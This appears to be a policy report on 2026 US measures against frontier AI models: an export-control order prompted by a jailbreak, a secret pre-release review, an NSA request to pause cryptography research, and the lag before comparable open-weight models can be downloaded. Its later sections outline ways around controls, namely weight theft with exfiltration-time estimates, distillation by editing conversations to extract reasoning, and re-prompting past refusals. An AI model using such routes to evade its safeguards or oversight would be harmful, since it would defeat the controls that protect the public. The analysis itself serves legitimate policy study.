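But this also means that much depends on who tests the weaker models and how. In June, Anthropic ran those tests, and it had an obvious interest in a low score. The draft partly guards against leniency by letting reviewers raise the calculated level, for example if a jailbreak combines dangerously with other known ones, but never lower it. The scale helps less with the government's broader worry, because it grades jailbreaks that have been found, not the chance that someone will find a worse one.

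### How the letter worked

Most US export controls are based on a public list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's part of Commerce, assigns a chip or a program to a category, and exporters look up whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter, privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without the public comments that a new rule would normally involve.

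Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issues a public rule. Unlike those letters, which concern physical goods and named customers, Lutnick's concerned a service and applied to every foreign national.

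He relied on two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

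The letter then applied the licence requirement to every kind of transfer the regulations recognise, including sending the models out of the United States, moving them between foreign countries and passing them on within a foreign country. It also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats it as though her employer had shipped the code to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

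The first provision is a poor fit for a worldwide order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground "without precedent". Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries out. Commerce might defend the order's scope by pointing out that a Chinese officer can pose as a customer in Canada, but he can also pose as one in Ohio, and the order did not restrict Americans.

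On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read it, the section of the act containing the second provision requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler's testimony about the lack of a formal interagency review suggests that Lutnick had not followed the process.

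### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Suppose an accountant in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer. The model's weights stay on a server, and she never sees them or the source code. Lutnick's letter covers her only if something the law controls has reached her, which could be the model itself, the answer, or access to the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the weights fit export law best because they are the actual technology. A control on them would reach some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any customers. In the short term, it might even lock out researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

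The legal case for controlling the models' answers is stronger than it first appears. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Working attack code might qualify, and Anthropic does release each answer to the user. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, so it covered their harmless answers as well as their dangerous ones. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

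#### Cloud computing

Commerce therefore had to treat access itself as an export, which conflicts with its own past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

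In January 2026 the House passed a bill to address the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign access to American technology over the internet, but the House vote alone does not change the law. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The inference is fair but not strong, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

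#### Object code and distillation

Commerce's best reply is probably that rivals can use hosted access for distillation. If a rival can rebuild much of the model from enough of its answers, then selling those answers gradually transfers the model to the rival.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

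The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. BIS wrote the exclusion for object code into its rules and has written nothing similar for AI models, so a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only object code. The regulations' definition of technology also includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was not written with large language models in mind.

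#### The exception for published material

Under § 734.7, the regulations do not apply to software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review presents this exception as a plausible defense for Anthropic. Nobody had published Fable 5's weights, so the exception would not help if the weights were the controlled item. Commerce, however, was treating access to the model as a release of it. On that theory, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public before the letter arrived, in a product it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If access is not a release, there was no export that needed a license.

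Commerce therefore has a problem with Fable 5 under either view. The problem is smaller for Mythos 5, because only selected partners could use it. A court might also decide that selling accounts does not count as publication, since the company can close an account at any time.

Experts disagreed about how well the legal framework would have held up. Rozenshtein found it "facially plausible" three days after the letter was sent, before the letter's text was public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, wrote that these laws suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". That description fits an engineer emailing a blueprint much better than a chatbot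 with customers around the world.

### Would another law have worked?

Commerce could have put the models on its public control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule that created the category. The category would not have addressed hosted access, because it covered only weights.

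Sanctions law covers more than exports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services". A sanctions order could therefore have restricted access to Fable 5 without anyone having to prove that access is an export.

An order under the emergency powers act would have run into the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), which stops the president from using that act to block trade in "informational materials", traditionally things like books and films. A chatbot's answers are arguably the same kind of information, although no court has decided this. The Commerce Department's export regulations have no such limit.

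Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which covers foreign threats to American information technology. The order deals with imports rather than exports, and it asks officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries, a category that would be hard to apply to ordinary users in Denmark or Japan. Sanctions law also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, which let Commerce act within a day. Commerce can't simply borrow the Treasury's broader wording on cloud services, because Congress gave the two departments their powers in different statutes.

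### How it ended

The talks produced a partial settlement on 26 June. Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could vet a list of named organisations for Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe for users nobody had vetted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

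Four days later he ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which covered every kind of export, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Anthropic announced the same day that it would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for the government's tests.

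The withdrawal also ended the only known court challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had sued in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and it also relied on the Berman Amendment. It dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off a commercial AI service "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

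Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly approach for next time. Once Commerce has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish them in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. He also warned that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order. In November the government restricted exports of AI chips again, according to a headline in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. But by early December Commerce did not appear to have published any general rule on access to hosted models.

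## Is government review before release voluntary?

Review is formally voluntary, because Executive Order 14409 invites developers to show the government new models before release but doesn't require them to. But the leading companies have had good reason to accept since 12 June, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Outsiders can't tell exactly what the review involves because the administration has not published its rules, which it reportedly finished in August.

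### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed on 5 June, creates a process with four steps.

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
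3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The section imposes duties only on the agencies. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development qualifies, hand it over and help choose the partners. The section ends by stating that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

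The order doesn't say what happens after the thirty days end. An NSA analyst who found a model alarming could not use the order to stop its release, and developers get no formal approval if reviewers have no concerns. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn why its model counted as covered. The company also can't sue to enforce the order, because its general provisions, like those of most executive orders, create no legal rights.

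The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it to themselves.

### GPT-5.6 and the green light

The Congressional Research Service noted that the agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. OpenAI went through a review five weeks before that deadline. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, opened his announcement with "Bad news". OpenAI instead started with "a small group of trusted partners" and said the government had requested this.

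OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, which leaves open whether officials approved the list or only received it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats that phrase as evidence that companies now need approval.

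OpenAI itself said that it had changed a launch at the government's request. This is some of the best evidence in the debate, although the delay was only twelve days and companies often launch products in stages. OpenAI never said that anyone had threatened it, but officials hardly needed to, because they had taken a competitor's models out of use two weeks earlier.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. His complaint about hiring seems overstated. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In June, the government had testers but no published standard for them to apply.

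### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts but argued that the review "must be public". Several senators had already written to ask for details. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release any details.

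*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters abroad because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique, so the two articles are one expert's opinion.

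Secrecy probably hurts the largest developers least because they deal directly with the officials. A smaller company approaching the frontier can't look up whether its next model will need a review or how long to allow for one.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It therefore deals mostly with how companies supervise their own models, not with when they may release them. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

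Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the following week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force's job is to put the accord into practice, and that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. Clayton knows that model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. But the law requires brokers to join that body, and the commission can overrule it. An AI body would have no mandatory membership or government override unless Congress provided them.

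On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. A month later, by 31 January, it must write its internal control standards and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping its promises, according to IT之家, citing Semafor. The companies haven't settled which "critical areas" the new controls should monitor.

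Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, covered the same deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that a company faces no penalty for missing them. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that breaks a public promise, but it would struggle to do so when the promise is this vague.

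| Step | What a company has to do | Penalty for declining | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Nothing | None | In force |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 (June) | Nothing in law; OpenAI complied | None announced | Over since 8 July |
| Framework (August) | Unknown | Unknown | Unpublished |
| White House accord (September) | Keep its promises on controls, audits and oversight | None | First deadline 31 December |
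| Super Intelligence Force (October) | Report incidents, at the task force's urging | None announced | Has agreed deadlines for the accord |

### A request to stop research

The cryptography affair of December 2026 went beyond release, because it concerned what companies may study in their own laboratories.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that is easy to set but was believed to take far too long to solve. One common system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Another uses elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

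While testing unreleased models, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had promptly told the government. They did not disclose which systems were affected, what methods they had used or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

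VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told officials of faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA and two other government offices said publicly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Its guidance told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use.

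#### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

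On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had asked the two companies to stop one line of research. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a request, but they argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to say this if nobody had suggested slowing down. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks.

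#### Goldwasser's objection

The companies credited their argument to Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose and when, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

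She is right that a pause can't keep mathematics secret for long, but the NSA may have only wanted to avoid creating more for a thief to steal. Once officials knew that some of the old systems had to be retired, further work on breaking them would add little to the warning. A short pause could therefore make sense even if a rival will eventually find the same weakness.

This argument supports pausing only work that turns a known weakness into a working attack. The reported request covered cryptography research in general, which would include testing the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. Much of the internet is about to move to the new standards, so everyone should want this kind of research.

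#### What secrecy cost

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what happened when the government issued a warning without details. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to rely on hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that someone had "broken" P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, though he added that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. Cloudflare's chief executive advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories.

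This would have been little help to a hospital IT manager deciding which system to replace first. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down. Publishing the attack would have been worse, but the government could presumably have named the affected systems without explaining how to break them. The argument against naming them is that it would tell rivals where to look.

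Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could know. But because the NSA breaks codes itself, it is an awkward choice to supervise the only teams outside government that may be catching up with it.

### Is this licensing in practice?

A licensing system normally has a ban on acting without permission, a standard for getting permission, an official who decides, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. The current arrangement has some of these. No law bans a developer from releasing a model without approval, and the standard is secret. The NSA director decides which models are covered, though it isn't clear who approved GPT-5.6. The penalty is an export control, which the government has used once and officials have since mentioned as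 a way to keep companies in line.

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, and that experts across the political spectrum agree. Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm, called the change a move from laissez-faire to licensing and warned that it could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The AI newsletter Transformer, which wants tougher rules, also describes the current approach as licensing in effect. Their shared description is more believable because they disagree about whether tighter control is a good idea.

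The evidence is best for June and July. After that it depends heavily on VandeHei, who reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally" slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name these models, which may include the two from June. If he is right about the others, companies have already needed something very close to a licence. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it treated the model as having reached the highest cyber risk level in its own framework. Either any review of Astra was not very strict, or its safeguards were good enough to pass.

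An informal system is also easier for the government to defend in court. According to Just Security, courts would immediately block a mandatory permit that had no plausible basis in statute. A request is much harder to strike down, because the company would have to prove that a threat lay behind it. The company would also be suing officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

The review is voluntary in that a company may legally refuse it, but refusing would be a large commercial risk for a company with a model near the threshold. The review hardly affects other companies.

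### Four ways to abuse it

Critics fear that a president could use this power for purposes unrelated to security. They name four dangers, some of which have much more evidence than others.

Secrecy is the best documented, since nobody disputes that the framework is unpublished. It also makes the other three harder to detect.

In August a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though the ruling was not about release. An appeals court rejected a similar claim about a second label, so the evidence of motive is disputed. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June export controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same, but it argues that this administration's record gives people little reason to trust its word.

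The centre imagines officials showing favouritism by making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but because "trusted partner" is undefined, neither would clearly break a rule.

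The last danger is government pressure on what models say. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the centre can easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. No such demand has become public. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress speech, so a company that could prove such a demand would have a good case, but it would have to decide whether winning was worth delaying its product.

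The James Madison Institute expects these problems to outlast Trump, arguing that a regulatory choke point designed with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since the US government licenses drugs and aircraft without routinely using that power against its critics. But those licensing systems have published standards, written decisions and a way to appeal to the courts.

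### Why officials might want discretion

The government has good reasons to keep some of the process secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, and the scores would mean little. A rival state might also learn from a published threshold which abilities American intelligence agencies fear most.

Speed is another reason, because writing a regulation usually takes many months and a cyber standard can become obsolete sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family OpenAI launched in June, could not take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, but September's GPT-6 Astra could. VandeHei also argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. He calls the government's quiet work with the companies "smart, proactive thinking", though he too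 can't explain why it hides the heavier regulation.

But these are arguments for keeping the tests secret, and the government has kept the rules secret too. Medical boards don't show candidates the exam questions in advance, but they publish the syllabus, explain how to pass and let people appeal. The administration could do something similar without helping hackers, by publishing who conducts the review, how long it can last, which abilities it tests for and what a company can do if it disagrees.

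### Proposed remedies

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest remedy, and it needs no new law. With published criteria, OpenAI would have known in June what it had to show. Publication would also expose some abuses, because an official applying a published cyber test would find it hard to justify a question about a model's politics. It would do less to stop a determined official, who could simply claim that a model had failed a classified test.

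The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

Court review works only if it is quick. The June controls ended after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on them. A right to sue would have helped Anthropic very little unless the government also had to defend its decision within a few days.

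A time limit would have done more, such as a rule that any restriction expires after 14 days unless officials renew it with written reasons. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to give his reasons on 26 June, the day he let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. An official could still renew a bad order repeatedly, but he would have to sign a written justification each time.

A congressional override would probably achieve little. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision by its vote alone. Both houses must pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it to protect his own order. Overturning the veto takes two-thirds of each house. It would be better for a restriction to end after a few months unless Congress votes to continue it.

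#### The bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December. Politico had published a fourth in October, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The Next Web reported on the draft's contents.

| Bill | Who tests the models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
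| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | Always, until it grants approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the commerce secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
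| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Center for American Progress also counted the original version of the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which had been introduced by August, as early attempts to deal with these problems.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. They mainly object that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, while the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. That gap also creates a risk of abuse, because for a year and a half the secretary would have clear legal authority to do what Lutnick did in June, without most of the bill's other measures to guide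 him.

All three congressional bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Anthropic's draft has the firmest check on officials, since a judge would have to agree before they could block anything. That check may be too firm, because a government that must prove an "imminent" catastrophe could lose in court over a model that only makes serious attacks much easier. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic would benefit from a high standard of proof. Its draft would also override some state laws, while the three congressional bills would leave stricter state laws in place. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

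Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed a lighter approach, which the James Madison Institute supports. Companies would agree to share any model with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, and the government would respond through existing channels. This needs no new legal power that officials could abuse. But officials could still threaten companies with export controls, and a company could still refuse to share its model.

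None of the bills is close to passing, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

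## Can controls work once comparable models can be downloaded?

A control on a closed model can work for a few months, until a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. In late 2026 the delay was about three months for general ability, by one measure, and six to seven months for cyber ability, by another. Those months are very useful if the controlled model can do something no other model can, but they make little difference otherwise.

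### How long the delay lasts

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the open model's weights becoming public. The scores came from an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic had reached that score with Claude Fable 5.1. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Earlier gaps at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

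The cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests into one score. In October, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), which gives a lag of six to seven months. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

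The two figures differ partly because Epoch AI made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. But open-weight models also seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short problems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on both. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

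| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Practice network, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
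| New practice networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not.

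The last row of the table comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two models performed about equally on three new networks with stronger defences than the old ones, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

This way of counting is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know how long after a closed model's release anyone will be able to download its equal. Raschka instead measures back from an open-weight model to the most recent closed model it has matched. The two periods can differ greatly because open-weight models catch up in jumps. When Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days, it also surpassed Fable 5, which had been out for 148. So if the government had kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market indefinitely in June, it would have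 delayed public access to comparable general and cyber capabilities by about five months.

### What five months are worth

A model's marginal risk is H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the harm we expect over some period if a developer releases the model, and H₀ is the harm we expect over the same period if the developer doesn't release it but every other tool stays available.

A rough estimate of what a control prevents multiplies three numbers:

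harm prevented = *a* × *t* × *s*

Here *a* is the extra damage attackers could do each month with the model, compared with the tools anyone can get, *t* is the number of months until someone publishes a comparable model, and *s* is the share of attackers who have no other way to get the same ability in the meantime. All the figures below are invented except the five months.

| Who else has the ability | *a* | *t* | *s* | Harm prevented |
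|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, except a few states | $100 million | 5 months | 80% | $400 million |
| Three rival hosted models | $100 million | 5 months | 10% | $50 million |
| A model anyone can download | none | 0 months | 0% | none |

Suppose the control also costs $20 million a month in lost work and delayed repairs, or $100 million over five months. It is then worth its cost in the first row but not in the second, although the model is equally dangerous in both. Weaker models reproduced the Fable 5 finding in June, which would put that jailbreak near the bottom of the table. Officials who feared the next jailbreak were in effect arguing that Mythos 5's full ability belonged in the first row, and given AISI's tests, they were probably right.

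The formula is crude and may understate the value of a delay, because it leaves out the repairs that defenders make during their head start, which keep preventing damage after the weights can be downloaded. It also treats *s* as known, but nobody knows its value. Attackers buy stolen accounts and share tools, and a control on one company's model may only send them to another's.

Once a comparable model can be downloaded, attackers have little reason to go back to the hosted one. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task.

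Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that open-weight models had already settled the question. This was premature, because the best of them was still four to seven months behind on AISI's tests, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The question was not settled until November.

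### Ways around a control

Publication is the most obvious route, and it needs no wrongdoing at all. There are three others.

A spy or an employee might steal the weights. No confirmed case involving a frontier model was public as of December 2025, but weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The size of the file offers some protection. If a closed frontier model is about as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.56 terabytes, a thief could copy it in three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying would take 144 days, and the weights might no longer be worth stealing by then.

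Theft harms some of the government's aims more than others. A state that stole Mythos 5 would probably keep it to itself, so the theft would defeat an attempt to deny the model to rivals but wouldn't give ransomware gangs access to it.

Distillation is slower and harder to tell from ordinary business. A laboratory trains its own model on a hosted model's answers and, if it can get it, the reasoning behind them. The laboratory still needs a good starting model and plenty of chips, and its model learns mostly about the topics it asked about. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, says Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts in October. The company responded by separating its models from one another more strictly and by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning.

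Controlling access has a second benefit if Chinese laboratories catch up partly by copying American models through distillation, because keeping a model away from them then also lengthens *t*. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since laboratories rarely disclose what they trained on. A nationality rule would also be a clumsy way to keep models from these laboratories, because a reseller in a permitted country could open accounts for them.

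Finally, a foreign developer can build a comparable model, and no American release rule applies to it. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have kept publishing their weights, but they can do so only while Beijing allows it. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. A Chinese official could worry that a downloadable equivalent of Mythos would threaten China's own banks. If Beijing did stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, the wait for a downloadable equivalent would depend on companies like Amazon, whose Ergo took about six months to match Fable 5.

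### Where a government can still act

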